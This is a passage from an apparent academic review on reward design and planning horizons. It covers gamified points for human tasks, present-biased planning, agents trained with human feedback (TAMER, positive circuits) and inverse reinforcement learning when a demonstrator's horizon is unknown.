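When players saw dollars and stars separately, they did no better than players without stars. When the stars already included the dollars, the median result rose from a loss of $0.73 per round to a gain of $0.17. Players evidently didn't add the two themselves, so even correct rewards can fail if people have to combine them with something else.

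### Points on a to-do list

The other two experiments were closer to everyday life. In the first, 111 people had ten days to complete five writing assignments. They received $20 if they finished all five, and much less otherwise. The researchers modelled the assignments as a decision problem in which the state records the finished tasks and each task carries a penalty for the time and effort it takes. They estimated these penalties from an earlier survey and computed points for each task from the optimal values. Participants earned more points for more unpleasant tasks.

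| Display | People | Finished all five |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 29 | 58.6% |
| Same points for every task | 28 | 53.6% |
| Computed points | 28 | 78.6% |
| Computed points shown as dollars | 26 | 92.3% |

In the two groups with computed rewards, 85.2% of people finished, compared with 56.1% in the two control groups. That is a large effect, and equal points for every task produced no such gain. But the groups were small: in the cleanest comparison, 22 of 28 people finished with computed points and 15 of 28 with equal points.

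Nearly all of the benefit came from getting people started. With computed rewards, 87% completed a first assignment, compared with 60% without them. Of those who completed one, 95% went on to complete all five, with or without computed rewards.

In the last experiment, participants had a week to work on ten assignments. Five made up a project worth $20, and the other five, which were just as much work, made up a project worth $1. The computed points were positive for the $20 project and negative for the $1 project. Of the people given these points, 11.1% worked on the $1 project, compared with 32.6% of people given a plain list and 41.9% of people whose points depended only on the length of each task. More people completed the $20 project with computed points than with the plain list (42.2% compared with 34.9%), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in groups of about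 45.

Lieder and his co-authors replicated the main result of the flight experiment twice, in their second experiment and in a follow-up to it. In *A mathematical principle for the gamification of behavior change*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022) apply the approach to changing people's behaviour. All this work comes from the group that developed the method. An independent trial using tasks people chose for themselves, over months instead of days, would be a much harder test.

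### Do people learn to plan, or only to follow the points?

In the flight game, a player with ideal shaping only has to pick the larger number. The instructions for the most successful display of stars told players to do this. The players' good results show that people respond to the rewards, but they don't show that the players became better at planning.

People adapt how far they plan to what a task requires, so rewards that make planning unnecessary might even weaken it, as Lieder and his co-authors acknowledge. A preliminary follow-up suggested that the extra rewards did no harm once they were removed and players stayed in the same environment, but the researchers didn't test whether any effects carried over to other environments.

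An alternative is to reward the thinking itself. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022), participants guided a spider through a web in three moves. Each place on the web hid a gain or a loss, which participants could pay $1 to reveal by clicking. The clicks showed which consequences a person considered, and in what order. Gains and losses were at most $4 on the first move, $8 on the second and $48 on the third, so the best strategy was to look at the final destinations first.

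The researchers built a tutor that treats each click as an action with its own long-run value, which is how much the click is likely to improve the final choice, minus its cost. The method applies the logic of reward shaping to steps of thought. After a poor click, the tutor made the participant wait and highlighted what they should have clicked instead. Other participants received feedback only on whether they had moved in the right direction, or practised without feedback.

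Everyone then took a test without help. In one experiment, the test was the same three-move task. In another, it was an unfamiliar five-move flight task in which information cost three times as much. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 100 means optimal.

| Feedback in training | Same task | Flight task | Looked at the end first, same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 57.5 | 66.1% |
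| On moves | 73.5 | 57.0 | 64.5% |
| On clicks | 94.4 | 74.6 | 97.7% |

People who got feedback on their moves learned no more than they would have from practice alone, but those who got feedback on their clicks learned a strategy they could use in a different, harder task. In a third experiment, the advantage on the flight task was still there 24 hours after training.

The flight task also had its largest gains and losses at the end, so the same strategy suited it. People can learn to start from the end without learning to plan well in general. Callaway and colleagues did find that a second tutor worked better than practice alone in a task where near and distant rewards mattered equally. But in that task, too, the tutor could calculate the best strategy and had access to every step of the participant's thinking, which is rarely possible outside the laboratory.

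Computed points are closer to the feedback on moves, since they show which action is best without explaining why. The result for that feedback is therefore a reason to doubt that points teach planning, but it is only indirect evidence because the feedback consisted of messages rather than rewards.

Designers can also reward habits that help people learn, without calculating any optimal values. In *Brain Points*, O'Rourke, Haimovitz and colleagues (2014) changed the rewards in Refraction, a game that teaches fractions. Children earned points for effort, trying new strategies and gradual progress instead of for performance. In a study with about 15,000 children, the new points led children to play longer and use strategies more, and led more low-performing players to keep going.

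The sample is far larger than in the other experiments, and the children played a real educational game. But the main results concern persistence, which is useful for learning but not the same as learning. The points are also based on a psychological theory about what makes children persist, so the study provides little evidence about rewards designed for a particular planning depth.

A later experiment combined the two approaches by awarding "optimal brain points" for each study choice according to its calculated long-term benefit to the learner. More participants attempted a difficult skill, persisted after failing and eventually mastered it. Because the points rewarded learning itself, even people who only followed the points gained a skill they could keep.

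### Present bias

The people with five writing assignments knew about the $20 bonus and the deadline from the beginning, so a short planning horizon is an odd explanation for why so many never started. Economists would more readily describe them as present-biased, meaning they see distant consequences but give too much weight to the present.

In the simplest version of present bias, an agent counts an immediate reward or penalty in full and multiplies everything later by a number β below 1. With β = 0.5, any later reward counts half as much as an immediate one, whether it arrives tomorrow or next year. In cell 3 of the corridor, both exits lie in the future, so β reduces both values by the same factor and the agent goes right, whereas a depth-3 planner goes left. In cell 1, where the small reward is immediate, the present-biased agent takes it if β is below 0.19.

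*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a project as a task graph, in which points are stages of progress and arrows are steps with costs. The agent receives a reward when it reaches the final point. At each stage, it finds the route that seems to have the lowest total cost, counting the next step's cost in full and multiplying all later costs by β. It takes one step and then calculates again. If even the lowest total seems to be more than β times the reward, it gives up.

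Suppose a project has two steps, which take 2 and 6 units of effort, and finishing it brings a reward of 11. With β = 0.5, the agent first weighs 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 units of effort against a reward of 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, so it starts. After the first step, it weighs 6 units of immediate effort against the same 5.5 and gives up. It has put in 2 units of effort for nothing, although finishing would have left it 3 better off overall. A depth-1 planner would never have started, and a planner that looked far enough ahead to see the reward would have finished.

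The same agent can also put off a task indefinitely. If a task takes 1 unit of effort today and the effort grows by a factor of 1.9 each day, doing it tomorrow always seems slightly easier, because 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95. After five days of delay, the task takes almost 25 units. Kleinberg and Oren show that the wasted effort can grow exponentially with the size of the task graph.

### Where to put rewards for a present-biased agent

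In the two-step project, a reward for completing the first step wouldn't help, because the agent would collect it and still give up. Raising the final reward above 12 would work, and so would dividing the second step into two halves that cost 3 each, which requires no extra reward. The agent would then see a cost of 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 before the first half and 3 before the second, both below 5.5.

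Ideal shaping works here too. Without further discounting, the project is worth 3 at the start, 5 after the first step and 11 once only the reward remains. The agent gets 2 points for the first step and 6 for the second, which offset the effort, and it loses points if it gives up. Every step towards completion is then worth 0 and giving up is worth less, so the agent finishes whatever its β is. This may be why computed points helped people to start writing, but the calculation assumes that people feel points as strongly and as immediately as effort.

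Unlike points, rewards paid in money cost the designer something. Albers and Kraft (2016), in *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents*, study a designer who can place rewards at any stage, can't take any away, and has a limited budget for the rewards the agent collects. They prove that deciding whether any arrangement gets the agent to the goal within the budget is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem remains NP-complete with a budget of zero. Even then, the designer may be able to lead the agent to the goal with rewards that the agent plans to collect but never reaches because it changes its plan on the way. Such a scheme exploits people's bias and might not work on the same person twice.

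Removing options can also help, as when a teacher sets a fixed order for assignments. *Time-inconsistent Planning: Simple Motivation Is Hard to Find* (2019) shows that finding the best single path is easy, but the problem becomes NP-complete if the agent keeps a choice at even one stage. These results concern the hardest cases, so a computer can still check every possibility for a to-do list with five items.

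All these schemes assume that the agent doesn't foresee its own bias, but many people do, and they set themselves deadlines or avoid temptation. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016), Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan find that for agents that foresee their bias, a larger reward isn't always more motivating.

The designer may also not know how biased a person is, just as the designer of a shaped reward may not know the planning depth. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) shows that the extra reward needed because of this uncertainty is limited if the designer can charge penalty fees. If a person's β is constant, the designer needs at most about twice the reward that would be enough with full knowledge. If β changes over time, the factor is at most 1 plus the ratio of its highest to its lowest value, which is at most 3 for someone whose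 β varies between 0.4 and 0.8.

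## Which learner horizon suits rewards given by people?

People also use rewards to teach. A dog owner hands out biscuits, and a robot's trainer can press one key when the robot does well and another when it does badly. The best horizon for the learner depends on what people mean by their rewards. If a trainer considers the later consequences of an action before rewarding it, the learner only needs to look at the immediate reward. If the trainer rewards only results, such as reaching a goal, the learner has to work out which earlier actions led to them.

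### Learning to predict the trainer

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, is based on the assumption that the trainer has already looked ahead. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) explains that someone watching an agent has an idea of where its behaviour will lead, so their feedback contains information about whether an action is good in the long term. They can also give feedback within moments, whereas a task's own reward may arrive only at the end.

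Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe three parts of the method:

1. **Credit assignment.** People take time to react, so a key press usually refers to something the agent did a moment earlier. TAMER therefore divides each reward among the agent's recent actions. In one of Knox and Stone's tasks, it looked back between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds.
2. **Prediction.** From these examples, TAMER learns to predict how much reward the trainer would give for each action in each state.
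3. **Choice.** The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

A TAMER agent is therefore a depth-1 planner, which is equivalent to an agent with a discount factor of 0. In the corridor, a trainer could teach it to go right by giving 1 for each step right and −1 for each step left. But *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER learns a bad policy from a trainer who gives plain rewards and expects the learner to account for future ones. If the trainer gave only the corridor's original exit rewards, the agent would wander like any other depth-1 planner.

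The agent can still become better than its trainer. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes an experiment with Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER that uses neural networks, in which the agent outperformed the people who had trained it. People can sometimes recognise good play that they couldn't produce themselves. However, trainers have to judge the agent's behaviour step by step, because a depth-1 learner can't work towards a goal on its own.

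### Why mostly positive feedback traps a far-sighted learner

Knox and Stone noticed that other researchers who trained agents with human rewards had also used short horizons. Most had chosen discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas programmers who write their own reward functions rarely go below 0.9. One system used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so it discounted a reward one second away by 87%.

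They suspected the reason was that people prefer to give positive rewards. In data from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game, but their trainers gave them mostly positive rewards.

If a loop of actions earns positive reward overall, a far-sighted agent may repeat it instead of finishing the task, like the corridor agent that keeps collecting a bonus of 3. Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits, and first described the problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). Punishing the steps back can remove a circuit, but the punishment has to be large. Suppose a corridor trainer gives 1 for every step to the right, including the last. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent finishes only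 if the penalty for each step back is more than 0.71. Without discounting, the penalty would have to be more than 1.

### Testing different discount factors

In their first experiment, Knox and Stone used the mountain car task, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it is fast enough to reach the top of one. They took 19 models of human reward from an earlier TAMER study and trained new agents on each model, with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance with a discount factor of 1, and 18 of them did with a discount factor of 0.99.

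With every model, the agents collected more predicted human reward per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, so they hadn't failed to maximise reward. But the trainers had taught short-sighted agents, and might have given different rewards to far-sighted ones.

To address this, the second experiment had people train agents live. Each agent had to reach a goal in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Trainers recruited online pressed keys to give rewards of 1 or −1, and chose what to reward. Each agent used one of five discount factors (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1) and recalculated its plan about 40 times per step, so it acted almost optimally for the rewards it had learned. Training stopped after five visits to the goal or 300 steps.

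The 42 trainers in the analysis did worse as the discount factor rose. The difference in how many agents reached the goal all five times was clear between discount factors of 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006), less clear between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03), and could easily have been due to chance between 0 and 0.7. Of the 42 learned reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit, including half of the models from trainers who gave mostly negative rewards.

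### When a longer horizon works

Reaching the goal ended the attempt, so the agent could earn no more reward. Knox and Stone therefore made the task continuing instead of episodic, so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start and the rewards continued. In a continuing corridor, an agent that always went right and returned to cell 3 after each exit would earn 1 on every move, for a total discounted reward of 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that started in cell 7 and stepped back and forth without any punishment would get a total of only 4.7.

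With 107 trainers in the analysis, agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 now did about equally well. The average success rate was highest at 0.99, but the differences among the four were not significant. In a continuing task, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so it does no harm if a trainer tends to give high rewards overall.

Far-sighted agents also learned more than how to follow one route. Knox and Stone started the agents that had reached the goal five times from each of ten cells off the best route. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 found the goal from all ten. When the researchers blocked the best route, 9 of these 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at a discount factor of 0.9 and none at lower values. Some agents may have had more practice in the unfamiliar cells, which would exaggerate the difference in the first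 test. Still, an agent that has learned where the reward is can plan a detour. Learning only which action its trainer approved of would give it no reason to find one.

These results depended on planning over the whole grid, which is impossible in large tasks. Knox and Stone also tested an agent that simulated paths of 40 steps from its current position and so updated nearby cells much more often than distant ones. Even in the continuing task, this agent took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for the agent that planned over the whole grid.

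Knox and Stone suspect that positive feedback is again responsible. The agents began with value estimates of 0, so every reward made familiar cells look better than unexplored ones. The opposite happened in Sowerby and colleagues' chain, where penalties made untried actions attractive.

A final experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal. Trainers in the original episodic task could succeed by punishing everything, since the agent would then hurry to end the attempt. With a pit nearby, such an agent would jump into it. The pattern at a discount factor of 0.99 was broadly the same in both tasks:

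| Task | Plans over the whole grid | Plans mostly near its position |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | works for few trainers | works for some |
| Continuing | works for almost all | works for some |

In the episodic task with the pit, the agent with the weaker planner did better, probably because it was worse at finding the circuits that would have kept it from the goal.

Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learning for practical use because real tasks are usually too large to plan over completely. They regard far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as the more promising direction for research. They acknowledge that both recommendations are based on two small tasks and one way of giving rewards.

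### Rewards as signals

Knox and Stone looked for a learner that suits human feedback. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) examines what people intend by that feedback. A teacher might intend a reward as an incentive, which the learner will try to get more of, or as a signal that an action was right.

These intentions suit different learners. One that responds to incentives maximises the discounted sum of its rewards. One that reads signals tries to infer the teacher's target policy π\* from the feedback. If the teacher has given feedback f₁, …, f_t for actions a₁, …, a_t in states s₁, …, s_t, the probability of each possible target policy is

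$$P(\pi^*\mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; P(\pi^*)\prod_{i=1}^{t}P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*).$$

The last factor is high when the teacher rewards an action that π\* would choose or punishes one that it wouldn't. This learner never adds rewards together, so it won't repeat a positive circuit (a loop of actions whose rewards sum to more than zero) to accumulate reward.

In the experiments, people taught a virtual dog to walk to a house on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to follow a four-step path along two edges and keep off the four garden tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 separate moves, each by a different dog. They responded on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to 1 (a few treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

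Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that contained a positive circuit. Some of these circuits went back and forth along the path, with a reward in each direction. Others led the dog through the garden, where it received some punishment. To decide whether a mixture of reward and punishment was positive overall, the researchers asked participants whether a dog would prefer it to nothing. On average, a six-step loop along the path and back through the garden earned 1.20.

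People used different feedback strategies. One group of 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the signalling account predicts. Another group of 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. That would be poor feedback for a TAMER agent too, because it wouldn't show the agent which way to go.

### How standard learners responded

Ho and colleagues then let people train actual learning algorithms in three experiments with 180 participants each. Four of the six algorithms maximised reward, two by learning the value of each action through trial and error and two by planning with a map of the grid. The other two inferred the target policy from signals. Training lasted ten simulated days of up to ten steps each.

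Participants taught all six algorithms to stay on the path, but only the signal-reading ones reliably learned to enter the house. The others kept collecting rewards along the path. But all six learned the task when simulated teachers saved their large reward for entering the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden.

The algorithms that planned with a map are better at maximising reward than the trial-and-error learners, but people had less success with them. Similarly, Knox and Stone's weaker planner had an advantage over the stronger one in the task with the pit.

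Participants didn't respond by reducing the rewards for steps along the path, although they were told their bonus would depend on how well the learner later performed alone. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly larger rewards to the map-based learners than to the trial-and-error learners. The results were similar when the dog always followed its learned policy, without random exploration, and when the learner was a virtual child who had to stay off a white carpet.

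In Knox and Stone's episodic grid task, by contrast, all trainers of short-sighted agents gave mostly positive rewards, while most trainers of agents with discount factors of 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative ones. At least one trainer said they adapted deliberately after noticing that only punishment had an effect. But the totals could also have changed without any change in the trainers' strategy, because an agent that makes more mistakes gets more punishment. Ho and colleagues compared rewards for the same correct steps, so their test of adaptation is more direct.

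### What teachers might be assuming

People may create positive circuits for at least three reasons. They may assume that the learner is too short-sighted to find the circuit. They may be communicating which actions are right, without thinking of rewards as something to add up. Or they may be judging whether an action improves on the learner's current behaviour, and so praise a beginner for steps that they would later take for granted.

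The first explanation fits the circuits well, but two results count against it. In the first dog experiment, 25 of the 39 participants thought that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises to no feedback, and 27 thought the same of one shock followed by two biscuits. Most of them evidently believed that a dog cares about more than the next reward, though they may still have doubted that a dog could plan for such a sequence. In the later experiments, people watched learners exploit the circuits but kept rewarding the same steps, which is hard to explain if they had merely misjudged how far ahead the learners looked.

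The communication account explains this persistence more easily. When Ho and colleagues let one group give only physical feedback, from shocks to biscuits, and another give only scolding and praise, similar numbers created circuits (36 and 35 out of 40). Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, whereas a harmless punishment shouldn't work as an incentive.

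However, the training experiments don't compare these two explanations directly. All four reward-maximising algorithms looked far enough ahead to exploit a circuit. A depth-1 learner would often behave like a signal reader, since both choose the action the teacher praised. Success with signal-reading algorithms therefore doesn't show that the teachers had a signal reader in mind.

The third explanation makes a different prediction, because it implies that feedback for the same action changes as the learner improves. In cell 3 of the corridor, a step to the right would receive the following feedback from trainers who judge it in different ways:

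| What the trainer judges | Agent otherwise goes left | Agent otherwise goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the action is right | 1 | 1 |
| Improvement on current behaviour | −0.154 | 0 |

The improvement is negative for an agent that otherwise goes left, because the step only delays its exit. For an agent that already goes right, the improvement from each step equals the step's reward under ideal shaping. So if trainers judged improvement exactly, a competent learner would find no positive circuits.

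Ho and colleagues' second pair of experiments tests this prediction. The dog improved on a scripted schedule, whatever feedback it received. In the longer version, 41 people watched it complete the route perfectly for seven days in a row. Their rewards for correct steps along the path fell steadily but were still about 0.4 on the twelfth day, close to the value of praise. The six-step loop then earned 0.19 on average, which was no longer clearly different from 0. In the shorter version, with only two perfect days, the loop earned 0.67.

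The decline suggests that teachers take the learner's progress into account. They were able to judge it, since in the shorter version their ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. But if they had rewarded only improvement, the rewards should have fallen to 0 once the dog stopped improving. A teacher who mainly wants to communicate might also praise less over time, because the dog no longer needs to be told which steps are right or because the teacher is getting bored.

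Telling teachers how the learner works could help separate the first two explanations. If teachers create circuits because they think the learner is short-sighted, they should stop once they know that it plans ahead to collect as many biscuits as possible. If they are communicating out of habit, many would probably continue.

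## Can goals be inferred when the planning horizon is unknown?

The signal-reading algorithms in the dog experiments used a teacher's feedback to infer what the teacher wanted. An observer without any feedback can still try to infer someone's goals by watching them act. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes two motives from Ng and Russell's 2000 paper: such a reward could help to model how people and animals learn, and it could give an artificial agent something to pursue.

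An observer infers rewards from a demonstrator's actions using the same kind of inequalities that a designer uses to choose rewards for a target policy. The observer requires only that no optimality gap is negative, while the designer requires every gap to be positive. Many rewards meet the observer's requirement, including a reward of 0 everywhere, so Ng and Russell favor rewards that make the demonstrator's actions best by a wide margin. To calculate the gaps, the observer also needs to know how far ahead the demonstrator looks. Most methods assume that the demonstrator is optimal, apart from random mistakes.

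### One route, several explanations

Suppose an observer knows that the corridor's left exit is worth 1 and sees an agent go left from cell 3. A depth-3 planner goes left even if the right exit is worth 10, because that exit is beyond its horizon. An optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 goes left only if the right exit is worth less than about 1.23. An observer who assumes optimality therefore concludes that the agent has little or no preference for the right exit. If the right exit is in fact worth 10, an assistant acting on this conclusion would take the left exit and collect a discounted reward of 0.81 instead of 6.561.

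Watching the agent in all the other cells doesn't help. The depth-3 planner goes left from cells 1 to 3 and right from cells 5 to 7, and it is indifferent in cell 4, where both exits are four moves away. An optimal agent that values both exits at 1 does the same.

A different corridor can distinguish the two agents. If there are only four cells, an agent in cell 2 is two moves from the left exit and three from the right. The depth-3 planner that values the right exit at 10 compares 0.9 for the left exit with 8.1 for the right, and goes right. The agent that values both exits equally goes left.

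The observer may also be wrong about what the agent believes. An optimal agent that values the right exit at 10 still goes left if it thinks the right exit is locked. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this problem and treats an agent's model of the world, like its reward, as only partly revealed by behaviour.

### Inferring goals and limits together

Instead of assuming a planning depth, the observer can infer it along with the reward. Let θ describe both what the agent wants and how it plans. After seeing actions a₁, …, a_T in states s₁, …, s_T, Bayes' rule gives

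$$P(\theta\mid a_{1:T}) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t\mid s_t,\theta).$$

For example, an observer might think that the right exit is worth either 1 or 10 and that the agent's depth is either 3 or 7, with all four combinations equally likely. Seeing the agent go left from cell 3 rules out only the combination of 10 and depth 7, so the probability that the right exit is worth 10 falls from a half to a third. If the same agent then goes right from cell 2 of the four-cell corridor, only the combination of 10 and depth 3 remains. An observer who had assumed depth 7 would have rejected 10 after the first choice and couldn't have explained the second.

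*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applies this approach to agents that discount hyperbolically. Such an agent multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), so, like a present-biased person, it may abandon a plan when a smaller reward comes close. In the paper's model, θ contains the value of each option, the agent's beliefs, the discounting strength k, the randomness of its choices, and whether it foresees its own changes of mind.

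In one of their examples, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so an optimal agent who knew the area wouldn't take this route, whichever food she preferred. If Alice does know the area, the model infers that she either acts very randomly or gave in to a temptation she hadn't foreseen. In the second case, she must value the café more than the doughnut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by so much that she could resist the doughnut.

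In another example, an agent chooses the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café, whereas a model without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, that majority could be due to chance. Because the agent is fictional, the comparison can test only whether the model's inferences resemble people's, not whether either are correct.

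Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer the amount of computation behind each choice. They call this amount the budget, β. It can be a search depth or the number of positions a game program examines. They look for the reward parameters θ and budget parameters η that maximise

$$\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)}\log\sum_{\beta} p(\beta\mid\eta_i)\,\pi(a\mid s;R_\theta,\beta).$$

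Here η_i determines how often agent or group i uses each budget, and π gives the probability of an action for an agent with reward R_θ and budget β. Many planning methods reach depth 5 by extending a depth-4 search, so one long search also gives the predictions for all shorter ones. This avoids running a separate search for each budget, which would be slow.

The researchers compared this model with others on held-out data. The rival with an adjustable parameter varies the randomness of choices in the first two tasks, and in chess it varies how the search explores. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

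| Task | Best fixed budget | Other adjustable parameter | Inferred budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move in a maze | 16 | 20 | 44 |
| Colour a speaker means, grouped by skill | 83.3 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Colour a speaker means, grouped by difficulty | 83.3 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Next chess move, grouped by player's rating | 43.6 | 43.8 | 44.2 |

The large gain in the maze comes from simulated agents whose planning method the researchers already knew. Even there, the model made many wrong predictions despite recovering the budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues attribute these mistakes to errors in the inferred rewards. Some of these mistakes were unavoidable because the agents acted partly at random, but the rewards were evidently harder to recover than the budgets.

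Inferring the budget hardly changed the accuracy on human data. The inferred budgets were plausible, since they were larger for stronger chess players, for players facing stronger opponents, and in games with more time per move. Chess players all want to win, so this experiment shows that an observer can infer limits when the goal is known, but it doesn't test whether an observer can infer both at once.

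### Can the observer learn how someone plans?

These models work only if they include the demonstrator's real way of planning. A more ambitious observer might allow any way of planning and choose the simplest combination of planner and reward that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue against this approach in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

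Suppose a computer program describes everything an agent does. An observer could explain the behaviour with a depth-1 planner and a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state. A planner that seeks the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for the same actions, fits just as well. So does a planner that ignores its rewards. If the agent goes left in the corridor, these explanations would mean that it loves going left, hates it, or doesn't care.

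Each absurd explanation takes only slightly more code than the shortest description of the behaviour. The true explanation can't be much shorter than that description, because anyone who knows the agent's goals and way of planning can work out what it does. A preference for simplicity therefore can't rule out the absurd explanations, and may even favour them if people's real motives and biases are complicated.

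The usual reply is to add assumptions that most people would accept. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. This assumption isn't enough, since an optimal agent still looks the same as one that minimises the opposite reward. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows the demonstrator's rewards in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

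To test this, researchers simulated demonstrators in grid worlds of 14 by 14 cells, with rewards in seven of the cells. The short-sighted demonstrators planned only a few steps ahead. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrators' planning, then adjusted their estimate of the unknown rewards until the network's behaviour matched the demonstrations. They scored each inferred reward by how well an agent that optimised it would do under the true reward, as a percentage of the best possible result.

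| Method | Optimal demonstrator | Short-sighted | Short-sighted and noisy | Average of 12 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal, exact planner | 98.1 | 87.5 | 83.4 | 71.9 |
| Assume optimal, network | 87.3 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 67.0 |
| Assume noisy, network | 73.9 | 77.0 | 90.8 | 79.7 |
| Learn planner, some rewards known | 86.9 | 81.0 | 95.6 | 89.5 |
| Learn planner, no rewards known | 88.5 | 82.6 | 91.9 | 86.4 |

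Learning the planner gave the best average results, but when the short-sighted demonstrator made no random mistakes, this method did no better than assuming optimality. Shah and colleagues suggest that an observer can do well in these tasks just by finding the demonstrator's destination, if that destination is the best place to be. A short-sighted demonstrator may never reach the best place, but the place it does reach usually has some reward.

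The network also planned less accurately than an exact method. With an optimal demonstrator, replacing the exact planner with a network reduced the result from 98.1% to 87.3%. Wrongly assuming that a short-sighted demonstrator was optimal reduced it about as much, to 87.5% with the exact planner. Networks that learned how that demonstrator planned did worse, reaching only 81.0% or 82.6%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network far outweighs the benefit of learning a demonstrator's biases. However, the learned planners did better than the exact one when the short-sighted demonstrator was noisy.

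The assumption of near-optimality was essential when no rewards were known. The researchers normally trained the network to imitate an optimal agent before it saw any demonstrations. Without this training, the inferred rewards led to only 2.6% of the best possible result.

### Demonstrators with different horizons

Several demonstrators who share a goal can reveal more about it than a single demonstrator can. In intensive care, for instance, doctors who agree on what is good for a patient may differ in how quickly they take the patient off a ventilator. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) model such differences as different discount factors applied to a shared reward.

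If the observer knows the discount factors, a short-sighted demonstrator can supply information that is missing from a far-sighted one's choices. In the corridor, an optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 goes right from every cell if the right exit is worth more than 1.88, so this behavior sets no upper limit on the exit's value. An agent with a discount factor of 0.3 goes left from cell 3 and right from cell 4, so the right exit must be worth between 1 and 11.1. Together, the two agents' choices place the value between 1.88 and 11.1. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever the rewards around it. An optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so the observer can infer where that reward is.

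Much of this information is lost if the observer doesn't know the discount factors. The two corridor agents would make the same choices in every cell if the right exit were worth 100 and their discount factors were 0.81 and 0.09. These numbers are the squares of the original ones, and squaring doesn't change which exit an agent prefers, because the left exit is worth 1 and stays at 1. Observing more agents wouldn't help, since squaring their discount factors would leave their choices unchanged too.

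The squaring trick works because these agents always take the better action, even when it is only slightly better. Yao and colleagues also study agents that choose with some randomness, so an observer can infer how much better an action is from how often they choose it. Earlier researchers had proved that an observer who knows the discount factors of two such agents can identify the reward up to a constant from their behaviour. Yao and colleagues prove that if the observer uses the wrong discount factors, either no reward reproduces the behaviour or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that reward may be wrong.

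In their experiments with more than two demonstrators, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit. They conclude that both the reward and the discount factors can be identified in many applications. This conclusion is based on the tasks they tried rather than a proof, and it depends on the demonstrators' randomness following the assumed formula. For example, a demonstrator who makes more mistakes when tired could appear to have a different discount factor.

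### Why assume a shorter horizon than the real one?

An observer who knows the true horizon may still do better with a shorter one. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a demonstrator with a true discount factor γ₀ and an observer who infers a reward using a lower one, γ̂. If the observer has N examples of the demonstrator's choices, the loss from following the inferred reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

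$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}.$$

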